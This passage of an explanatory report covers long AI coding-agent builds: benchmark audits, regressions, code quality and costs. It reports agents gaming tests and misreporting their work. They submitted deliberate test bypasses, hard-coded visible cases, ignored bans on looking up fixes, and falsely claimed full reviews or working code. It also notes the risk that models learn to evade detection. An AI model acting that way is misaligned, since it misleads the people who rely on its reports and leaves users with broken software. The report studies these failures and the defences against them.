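Desai audited every SWE-Marathon run for shortcuts. A language model read each run's record, submitted files and grading output, then gave the run a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1. The score depended on what the agent's code and commands did, regardless of what the agent said about them.

| Suspicion score | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| *s* < 0.3 | Honest work, or only minor oddities | 1,121 (86.2%) |
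| 0.3 ≤ *s* < 0.85 | The agent tried something that looked like an exploit, but its submission contains no clear bypass of the tests | 47 (3.6%) |
| *s* ≥ 0.85 | The submission contains a deliberate bypass | 132 (10.2%) |

In total, 13.8% of runs contained at least one action that looked like an exploit. None of the 132 submissions with a bypass earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. Before the release, Desai's team told agents to attack the tasks and fixed 12 weaknesses that this exposed.

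The audit could find only exploits that left a trace in the record or set off one of the defences. A shortcut that escaped both the judge and the tests would look like a legitimate success. The 13.8% figure is therefore a lower bound, and the audit cannot rule out that an undetected exploit earned a reward.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* measures how far an agent's code falls short when the tests change. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with 110,000. The hidden tests mostly combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. If a program passes a share *V* of the visible tests and a share *H* of the hidden ones, the gap is

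*Δ = V − H*

*SpecBench* includes a test of Carlini's compiler, which he had not built for this benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the hidden ones (249 of 299), so

*Δ* = 97.8 − 83.3 = 14.5 percentage points.

Nearly all of the gap came from hidden tests containing invalid C, such as a function call with too many arguments. The compiler wrongly accepted these programs. The GCC torture suite, one of the suites that guided the agents, checks only that correct programs give correct results.

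*SpecBench* calls any positive gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. An agent can leave a gap like the compiler's without trying to cheat, because no visible test covered the missing behaviour. Inspection of the programs in *SpecBench* also showed that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for joining tables did not share information with the code for grouping rows.

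The gap widened with the size of the project. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.21.

Part of the widening may come from thinner testing. The smallest tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. The largest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one for every 844 lines. But adding visible tests did not reliably help. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to nine on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

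A harness can also select for special-casing. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program then selected a later version over it that only stored answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### False reports of success

An agent's final report can be false whether or not its code works. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved creating, extending or improving other agents, including one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could test their work on a few visible cases before it was graded on hidden ones. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' final reports on the creation and improvement tasks with the records of each run, and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted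 it, so failing the hidden cases was not enough.

Of the 40 reports that claimed completion, nine (22.5%) contradicted the records. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure did. In four of the nine false reports, the agent claimed that its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both visible cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In 13 of the 33 runs where the coding agent delivered an extended agent, the extended agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted.

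High scores on the visible cases were no more reliable. Eleven creation runs ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on those cases, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Each creation task had only two visible cases, which covered a small part of the requirements, so much of the shortfall may have come from unfinished work. In one of the eleven runs, however, the builder had hard-coded the agent to handle those two cases.

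False claims were more common in a test built around tedious work. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review every file in a folder small enough to fit in the context window. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

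In ordinary coding sessions, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%). Their figure covers any claim about the work, including a wrong count or a mistaken explanation of a bug, so it can't be compared directly with the 22.5% in *AgentSWE*. Among claims that agents later admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

An agent can also report success in good faith but be wrong. On a SWE-Marathon task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own test program, saw 34,212 checks pass and none fail, and submitted its work. The official tests were stricter and included invalid inputs that the submission wrongly accepted.

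### Countermeasures and their evidence

Held-out tests are good at exposing code that works only on the visible cases, as the stored-answer compiler's score of zero shows. However, they expose only the faults they cover, and a failed test does not show whether the agent cheated or missed something. *SpecBench* reports that in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, language-model judges detected the hacking better than held-out tests did. A builder also has to hide the test results from the agents, because a test that guides their next attempt is no longer held out.

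Grading agents' work in a separate environment protects the check from tampering. MirrorCode grades this way, and when Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the design works, although a later model might find a weakness that these agents missed.

Blocking internet access can keep agents from looking up fixes online, but it would not have stopped the exploits on SWE-Marathon, which all took place on the agent's own machine. Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. After Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' version histories, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks for which it had looked up the fix,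 so it had evidently looked up fixes for many tasks it could solve itself.

An independent judge can catch false claims if it has access to the records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work reports and the records behind them. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when given a one-sentence request to look for them, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when given a procedure based on the common types of false claim. A judge that uses the software can also notice problems the tests miss. One SWE-Marathon clone of Slack passed the server tests, but an agent operating the browser found that users could not get past the registration window.

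The evidence is weakest for explicit bans on partial work. Lin found that the instruction "no partial implementations" worked better than reminding agents to finish, but gave no figures. Bans on other shortcuts have often failed. On ProgramBench, agents looked up source code despite an instruction not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, reports that agents sometimes break such rules even while referring to them in their reasoning.

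Telling agents to test their own work has not clearly helped either. *AgentSWE* tried instructing agents to write extra test cases and run the finished program on them. The average score on PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but the difference was within the variation between runs. On a document-to-slides task, the average hardly changed.

A ban on partial work might encourage false reports if it leaves an agent no acceptable way to say that something is unfinished. It may be safer to tell the agent to finish everything it can and list the rest, since none of the admissions of partial work in *AgentSWE* proved false. No study has compared the two instructions.

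### Differences between models and over time

Rates of both behaviors vary widely between models, and a model that rarely cheats on tests may still misreport its work. The table shows the share of all SWE-Marathon runs in which the agent submitted a deliberate bypass, and the share of incomplete file reviews in which the agent claimed full coverage or hid the gap.

| Developer | Submitted a bypass (Desai) | Misleading report of an incomplete review (Smyth and colleagues) |
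|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.0% (GPT-5.5) | 90–96% (three GPT-5.6 models) |
| Google | 22.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | 9.0% (V4 Pro) | 85% (V4 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 2.0% (GLM-5.1) | 65–67% (two GLM-5.3 models) |
| Anthropic | 0.5–1.0% (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8) | 59–83% (Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) |

The harness may also matter. Among the GPT-5.5 failures that Desai classified, reward hacking accounted for 57% of those in Terminus 2 but 24% of those in Codex.

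In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though even the best model still had a gap. Smyth and colleagues found no similar improvement in honesty within the Claude and GPT families, where stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after an incomplete review. Before the GPT-5.6 models were released, OpenAI had trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Without results for an earlier OpenAI model on the same reviews, it is unclear whether the training reduced the problem.

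There is little sign of a general decline in these behaviours. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described increasingly clear cases of models exploiting scoring code while showing that they knew users did not want this. METR's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol led to The Decoder's headline *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of real coding sessions in which false self-reports made up a growing share of the agents' misbehaviour.

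METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, since this suggests people would notice more serious problems too. It also warned that a future model that seemed to misbehave much less might have learned to avoid detection.

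## Regressions, code quality and the limit on size

An agent working honestly can still undo earlier progress. Late in the compiler build, Carlini's agents kept breaking existing features, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. If regressions set that limit, the largest program agents can build depends on how often their changes break things and how many of these breakages they catch.

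### How a new feature breaks an old one

One cause of regressions is duplicated logic, which agents write so often that Carlini assigned one to remove it. Suppose a C compiler calculates the size of a data structure in two places, once when it reserves memory and again when it copies the structure. For a structure holding an `int` and a `double`, both places give 16 bytes. GCC uses 12 bytes on 32-bit x86 processors, so an agent changes the size to match, but only in the code that reserves memory. The copying code still moves 16 bytes and overwrites part of a neighbouring variable, so programs that worked before now give wrong answers.

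Hidden dependencies cause similar damage. A function that lists a program's variables may happen to return them in the order they were declared, and code elsewhere may rely on that order although nobody has documented it. An agent that speeds up the function can change the order and break code it never opened.

An agent in a new session has to find the copying code and the reliance on order, which a programmer who knew the whole project might remember. It cannot read everything, because at ten tokens a line, Carlini's 100,000 lines would take about a million tokens, roughly the whole of a very large context window.

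*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real library that reads schedules. The task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The library's developer redefined the name once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the calls inside the function that the task used. On a later task, the same agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version and failed when it started from its own.

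The usual problem seems to be that agents damage parts of the software outside their task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave ten models long series of requests on the same code, and nine of them failed most often by breaking behaviour unrelated to the request.

### A simple growth model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each change adds *g* working features and breaks each of the *N* existing ones with probability *p*. On average, a change then adds *g* − *pN* features, and growth stops when *N* reaches *g*/*p*. A project that starts from nothing has about

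*N* = (*g*/*p*)(1 − e⁻ᵖᵗ)

working features after *t* changes. If *g* is 1 and *p* is 0.001, the limit is 1,000 features. A gate that catches 90% of breakages lowers the effective *p* to 0.0001 and raises the limit to 10,000, provided that repairs cost nothing.

| Changes made | Working features without a gate | Working features with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 952 |
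| 3,000 | 950 | 2,592 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,321 |

The gate makes little difference in the first few hundred changes. This fits Carlini's experience, since he added his CI gate only near the end, when regressions had become a serious problem. Without a gate, the agents are still making changes at the same rate after 3,000 changes, but almost every change breaks as much as it adds.

It is optimistic to assume that repairs take no work and break nothing. At the other extreme, a repair could be as risky as any other change, restoring one feature and breaking each of the others with probability 0.001. A repair would then add no more to the number of working features than a new feature does, and the limit would fall back to 1,000 no matter how many breakages the gate caught. A gate therefore helps only to the extent that repairs are safer or take less work than the changes that caused the breakage.

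The model also assumes that any change can break any feature, but good structure limits which features a change can affect. If a program's design keeps that number to at most 200, a change breaks no more than 0.2 features on average, and the project can keep growing. Duplicated code and hidden dependencies have the opposite effect, because they let a change break features far from the code the agent edited.

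### Comparing the model with long series of changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents worked through a project's milestones on one codebase, so their earlier mistakes carried over into later milestones. Each milestone's score depended on how many required tests the agent fixed and how many existing tests it broke. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%, but scores exceeded 80% when every milestone started from the developers' own code.

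Deng and colleagues fitted the cumulative scores with the curve *y* = *a*(1 − e⁻ᵇˣ), which has the same form as the growth model, with *a* in place of *g*/*p* and *b* in place of *p*. The curve flattened for every AI model. The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but regressions accumulated and held the score down. Many processes produce a flattening curve, so the fit alone is weak support for the growth model. The steady addition of features and the accumulation of regressions are better support, because both are assumptions of the growth model.

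Broken features make later work harder, an effect that the growth model leaves out and that would lower the limit further. *BOBA* consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 Python projects. The agent starts a new session for each request and never sees the grading tests or learns whether it succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when none of its earlier ones was failing, and 78.1% when three or more were. Some of that drop occurs because hard requests tend to come together. But agents also failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points more often when building on an unnoticed mistake than when starting from the developers' code.

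*BOBA*'s headline comparison exaggerates how much mistakes spread from one request to the next. On average, agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole chains. Twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a large drop would occur even if mistakes never spread. The evidence that they do spread comes from the comparison from two starting points.

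Agents seldom repair old damage unless alerted to it. In *BOBA*, they eventually fixed between 14% and 33% of the tests that failed. Telling agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The share of chains in which an agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Repairs therefore carry some of the risk that the growth model's gate does not account for.

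### Cursor's error rate and larger builds

In the growth model, breakages per change rise with the number of features, but Lin reported a steady error rate as Cursor's browser grew. His report may not contradict the model, because his examples were mostly compilation errors and he gives no count of silent regressions. Cursor's planners also kept workers in different parts of the code, which limits how far a change can reach.

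An early version of the browser, without JavaScript, also hit a limit unrelated to regressions because its design could not grow into a full browser. Lin blamed his first instructions for not preparing the agents for the larger goal. But the agents recovered after they split the browser into separate packages, which suggests that a project can grow past the limit of its first design if the agents can rebuild it.

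Two later builds are larger than Carlini's compiler, which shows that 100,000 lines is not a general limit. The $44 compiler from Genesis has more lines, though not necessarily more working features. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached 13 million lines of Lean. Its proof checker rejects any proof that a change has broken, so almost no regressions get through, and a finished proof rarely needs to change anyway. Neither build provides a count of working features over time, which is needed to estimate *g*/*p*.

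Size also makes individual changes harder, even in well-maintained code. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 48 tasks, each covering everything that changed between two releases of a mature Python project, an average of 21 files. GPT-5.2 completed 23% of these tasks, compared with 73% of the much smaller ones in SWE-bench Verified. Each task started from the developers' code, so the agents' own earlier regressions cannot explain the gap.

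### Lattner's review of the compiler

Lattner read the compiler's public history and found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, the main subsystems had excellent design documents, and the agents had kept a consistent structure across the whole system, which earlier AI tools could not do. Lattner compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

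He considered the mistakes more revealing. The agents seemed to have designed parts of the compiler around the tests, so he expected it to do poorly on other programs. He thought the list of reported bugs confirmed this, and the "hello world" failure fits his view.

Carlini himself gave a similar verdict, calling the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Both men were judging code written by a model from February 2026, and neither measured how hard the code would be to change.

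### Measures of structure

Each program in ProgramBench has a human-written original, which Yang and colleagues compared with the agents' version for 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents used fewer files and functions than people had, wrote longer functions, and put most of their code at the top level of the project. GPT-5.4 typically wrote 96% of its final code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never edited an existing file.

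Some of this makes sense given the task. Nobody had told the agents that the program would need to grow, and a short program that does less needs fewer files. The sample also favours small programs, since agents rarely reached 75% on the large ones. ProgramBench shows how the models of May 2026 structured code when the structure had no consequences.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs, so the structure of their earlier code affects their later work. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone has to rework much of it at the second checkpoint. The agent starts each checkpoint in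 a new session with only the new specification and the existing code, and it never sees the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple branch. The weight, or "mass", of a function is

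mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. This is close to the average for agents' programs.

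| Measure | Agents' code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (Orlanski and colleagues) | 44% | 19% in 473 human repositories |
| Erosion (Orlanski and colleagues) | 68% | 34% in the same repositories |
| Code files, median (Yang and colleagues) | 3 | 15 in the originals |
| Functions, median for Opus 4.7 (Yang and colleagues) | 39 | 133 in the originals |
| Average function length for Opus 4.7 (Yang and colleagues) | 29 lines | 25 lines in the originals |
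| Cost of a checkpoint, last against first (Orlanski and colleagues) | 2.2 times | No human figure |

Code quality declined as the agents worked. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%, and the average number of complex functions grew from about 4 to 24. In one problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and repeated almost identical code for each of seven options.

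Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories, but much more slowly. The rates are hard to compare, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from sampled commits, many to mature projects. The list of wasteful patterns is also partly a matter of taste, since Orlanski and colleagues drew some of them from complaints on social media. The rise in duplication is stronger evidence of decline.

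### Whether quality matters if agents do the maintenance

These measures date from when people had to read the code. Tedium does not affect an agent reading a 240-line function, so untidy code may matter little if only agents will maintain it.

Pan and colleagues had agents do the same task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The experiment covered 1,996 pairs across 50 Python projects, five coding systems and two models. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own changes. The gap was 14 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

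Nearly all of that gap came from earlier failures. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests from a previous task, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code, with a success rate of 56.6% compared with 54.3% for the developers' code. Pan and colleagues also examined six properties of the agents' changes, including their size and complexity. None reliably predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'.

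*BOBA* found a similar result with longer series and newer models. When tests had confirmed that the earlier work was correct, agents scored on average only one point lower on agents' code than on human code, though the gap was 3 to 4 points for three of the eleven models.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger disadvantage for agent-written code with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They deleted functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue on the human version and on the rewritten one. It did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13 points.

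Ordinary measures of complexity and length explained little of the difference, and small changes in how the code checked input and handled errors explained it better. For example, the original function might reject a negative number, while the agent's version might treat it as zero. If no test covers that case, both versions pass, and the change shows up only when a later task depends on the error. Patel and colleagues describe this as poor maintainability, but it is also an undetected regression. If seen that way, their result agrees with Pan's, because the main harm in both experiments came from wrong behaviour that nobody had caught.

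A prompting experiment in SlopCodeBench also suggests that tidiness by itself does little for agents. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But it passed every test at only 18 checkpoints, down from 29, and each checkpoint cost 11% more. The drop in passes may be partly chance, but if untidiness were the main obstacle, one would expect cleaner code to improve the results, and it did not.

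The rising cost of checkpoints is weak evidence that building on their own code makes agents' work more expensive, because later checkpoints involve larger programs and may have harder requirements. When Pan and colleagues held the task fixed, agents that succeeded from both starting points used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code.

None of these studies follows a project for as long as a large build lasts. Pan's series had three tasks, and the developers' solutions typically changed only 17 lines. *BOBA* has 20 requests per chain. By comparison, Carlini's agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions. Untidy code might cause serious problems only after hundreds of changes, for example when an agent has to change the same logic in thirty places and misses two.

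People also still need to understand the code when agents get stuck. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) extends software researcher Lehman's old observation that programs grow more complex unless someone works to prevent it. It argues that when agents' changes drift from the intended design, their supervisors understand the project less well and so notice less of the next drift. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure this effect. Lattner similarly expects AI to turn badly managed code into something nobody can understand, and he requires his engineers to understand AI-written code as thoroughly as code they wrote by hand.

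Other agents cannot yet do this supervision by reading code alone. The models in *BOBA* judged finished work correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. For an unattended build, the evidence favours working on tests that catch regressions before tidying the code.

### Whether newer models have moved the limit

Carlini found that the size limit was higher for Opus 4.6, whose compiler could compile the Linux kernel, than for Opus 4.5, whose compiler failed on every large real project.

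*BOBA* allows a rougher estimate for later models, since all ten worked on the same chains in the same harness:

| Model | Chains completed | Chains in which a working test broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% |

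If each of the 20 requests has the same independent chance of breaking a working test, that chance fell from 2.7% with Opus 4.8 to 1.3% with Opus 5.5. In the growth model, halving *p* doubles the number of features at which growth stops, so by this estimate the limit roughly doubled in four months. The chains are too short to show any model reaching it. The improvement between the two OpenAI models was smaller.

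Scores on SlopCodeBench have moved much less. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints in Orlanski's experiments, and GPT-6 Astra did so at 16.3% (32 of 196) on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*. Claude improved more, from 8.2% with Opus 4.7 to 14.3% with Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those its program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. The proportion was nearly the same for GPT-5.5, at 26 out of 55.

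Regressions are only one cause of these low scores. The specifications leave the agent to infer how some unusual cases should work, and one wrong guess also fails every later checkpoint, even if the agent never breaks anything that worked. The structure of the code has not clearly improved with newer models. Erosion fell from 76% for Opus 4.7 to 70% for Opus 5.5, but rose from 49% for GPT-5.5 to 56% for GPT-6 Astra.

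Newer models may also be better at replacing a design that has stopped working. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has agents rewrite the live collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing after its launch. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96 on the same code. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Fable 5, released in June, scored 91. The benchmark covers only one task on one codebase, but it tests the kind of rebuilding that let Cursor's browser project recover from its first design.

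## Human work, agent hours and cost

Announcements of autonomous builds usually lead with how long the agents ran. For Carlini's compiler build, "The agents worked for two weeks" gives the elapsed time but not the total hours the agents worked, how much text they processed, what it cost, how much work people did, or how long a person would have needed to do the whole build. The elapsed time also depended partly on when Carlini chose to stop. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer behind MirrorCode, guessed that Carlini stopped on a gut feeling that progress was stalling, or because he didn't want to spend more than $20,000.

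### Elapsed time and agent time

If all sixteen agents ran day and night for 14 days, they worked 16 × 24 × 14 = 5,376 agent-hours. This is a maximum, because Carlini does not report how long any agent was stopped. At that maximum, the cost is about $3.70 per agent-hour.

Multiplying the peak number of agents by the elapsed time gives an upper limit on agent-hours, but the true figure can be far lower. For the Genesis compiler, Huang and colleagues recorded 666.4 agent-hours over 123.4 hours of elapsed time, an average of 5.4 agents running at once. The peak was 29 agents, which would give an upper limit of about 3,580 agent-hours, more than five times the recorded total.

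The recorded total of agent-hours measures how long sessions were open, not how much work was done, so it can't be compared directly with hours of human labour. Two consecutive top-level manager sessions spanned the whole run and account for 123 of the hours, though they presumably spent much of that time waiting for other agents. An agent may also write a few hundred lines in minutes and then wait an hour for tests.

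### Tokens and what they cost

As *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) notes, most of the tokens that studies report for long agent sessions are repeated text.

*Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) describes how 93 subagents using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model wrote a basic operating system that could run a version of Doom. The job took 15,314 model calls and cost $916.92 at list prices. The agents used 339 million input tokens, or 2.6 billion tokens in total including cached text, output and reasoning. The build took 12 hours, according to a Google post quoted in MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026).

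Dividing each bill by its token total gives about $9.35 per million tokens for Carlini's compiler, 35 cents for Google's operating system and one cent for the Genesis compiler. Model prices explain part of this gap, but the projects probably counted tokens differently too. The Genesis total includes cached text, which made up 97% of its input. Carlini's total averages only about a million input tokens per session. A session of 100 steps can easily send several million, so he probably left out most of the repeated text.

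Cursor has given no dollar figure for its browser, only "trillions of tokens". A screenshot in Willison's interview with Lin shows a counter at 13.4 billion tokens after 46 hours, for one machine with about 120 active agents. At that rate per agent, a rough estimate for 2,000 agents is a little under a trillion tokens in a week. Software Improvement Group's figure of 10 to 20 trillion therefore looks too high for the week-long run alone, unless the counter leaves out cached text, but it might fit the whole project.

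### How long a person would need

One program in the MirrorCode benchmark is gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees. Rein and the benchmark's other developers believe an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to build it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 built it in 14 hours for $251. The table converts the engineer's time to dollars at a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour.

| Measure | Low estimate | High estimate |
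|---|---|---|
| Human time | 2 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Working hours, at 40 a week | 80 | 680 |
| Human working hours per hour of the run | 6 | 49 |
| Human calendar time relative to the run | 24 times | 204 times |
| Human wages | $8,000 | $68,000 |
| Wages relative to the model's cost | 32 times | 271 times |

The agent's advantage over human developers looks about four times larger in calendar time than in working hours because the agent also works at night and at weekends. Calendar time matters to someone waiting for the program, but comparisons of labour should use working hours.

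The human times are guesses. Adamczewski said before the benchmark's release that its developers had no data on them, and called his own estimate of several weeks for another program of about 16,000 lines "extremely speculative". The high estimate for gotree is 8.5 times the low one, largely because nobody timed an engineer doing it. Engineers also differ in skill and knowledge of the subject, and nobody knows how long a person would take to get the last few outputs exactly right.

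The low estimate of two weeks looks optimistic. If the copy is as long as the original, an engineer would have to write about 200 lines of correct code an hour to finish in two weeks, compared with about 24 to finish in 17. Few people could keep up the faster pace, though a good engineer might write a much shorter program.

Timing people would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually has people attempt the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the result is 8. METR thinks its figures are probably too high for an expert, because the people it times know much less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day. In its notes on the limits of these measurements, METR (2026) also says that top engineers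 would be faster than the skilled professionals it recruited.

Having an agent do a job that would take a person ten weeks doesn't save anyone ten weeks if nobody would otherwise have done it. An analysis of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex used language models to estimate how long each contributor's changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates exceeded 24 hours of work on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The same applies to gotree, which already existed.

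Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $251 and half of attempts succeed, each success costs $502 on average, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Reporting the best of several attempts leaves out the cost of the failed ones. Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, while the best single model had a success rate of 56%.

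### The 19-day run

MirrorCode's unattended 19-day run cost $2,600, or $5.70 an hour. That is about a third of the hourly cost of the gotree run. The agent may have spent more of its time waiting for programs to run, or the model may have been cheaper.

Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. Someone who needed two months would work about 350 hours, less than the agent's 456-hour run. The agent would still finish in about a third of the calendar time, but its large speed advantage on gotree may not extend to the hardest programs. This comparison assumes that the agent finished, which it probably did not.

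### Why cost per line misleads

Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents a line. The Genesis compiler cost about 0.02 cents a line, roughly a thousandth as much, but only Carlini's can compile the Linux kernel.

Measuring cost per line also rewards bad code. Suppose agents spend $1,000 on a program of 10,000 lines, which is 10 cents a line. Another agent then spends $100 removing 5,000 lines of duplicate code. The program is better, but it now costs 22 cents a line. Any duplicate code in Cursor's browser would likewise make the project look cheaper per line.

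Line counts are a poor basis for estimating human effort too. Shape of Code's *Employment in the software business* points out that developers use different numbers of lines to do the same thing, and that estimates of how many lines a feature needs are very inaccurate. This is another reason to doubt Software Improvement Group's estimate that a codebase the size of Cursor's browser would take 110 person-years to write.

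Cost per passed test is more useful, but it depends on which tests are used. Huang and colleagues also had Genesis write a program that draws 3D graphics for web pages, at a reported cost of $36. It passed 2,017 of the 2,019 pages in an official conformance suite, or less than two cents per page passed. They also tested it on 38 selected pages from three.js, a popular graphics library, and only 16 of its pictures were close enough to the reference images to pass.

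### A ledger of human input

The published costs cover model use but not wages. The table lists the main kinds of human work in any build and what is known about each for the compiler, the browser and the gotree run.

| Human input | Anthropic's compiler | Cursor's browser | MirrorCode's gotree run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Carlini set the requirements and a few design points | Lin chose a browser; people split it into streams of work | Epoch AI chose the program and the features to test |
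| Writing tests | Carlini found suites, wrote checking scripts and added tests for mistakes he saw | Agents compared screenshots with reference images; **gap:** who prepared the images | Epoch AI used the original's tests, real data and AI-assisted generation |
| Building the harness | Restart loop, containers, task files and special roles | Six successive designs | Simple agent loop, isolated environment and scoring tool |
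| Rewriting instructions | **Gap** | Repeatedly, as the project and harness developed | **Gap** |
| Restarts | Automatic; **gap:** what happened after an agent killed its own loop | By hand in early versions; none reported in the week-long run | None reported |
| Rescue | Carlini added the comparison with GCC and the CI gate | New designs when agents stalled; none in the week-long run | None reported |
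| Final repair | Carlini tried to remove several limitations, with partial success; **gap:** how much he did himself | Lin merged a version that compiled; **gap:** who or what repaired it | None; Epoch AI grades the code as submitted |
| Total human hours | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |

The gap in the last row is the most serious. Carlini wrote that $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but a full comparison would add the value of his time on the tests and harness to the $20,000. That figure also covers only Opus 4.6, not his attempts with earlier Claude models.

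The gotree column separates human work from agent work most clearly, because nearly all the human work came before the run. That work was still substantial, and Adamczewski said that MirrorCode could have used several more full-time engineers. Epoch AI can spread the work over 25 programs and many models, while a company has to pay for tests and a harness for each product it builds. The gotree agent also had a finished program to copy, which people had designed and written.

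### How a run can be unaided when the project was not

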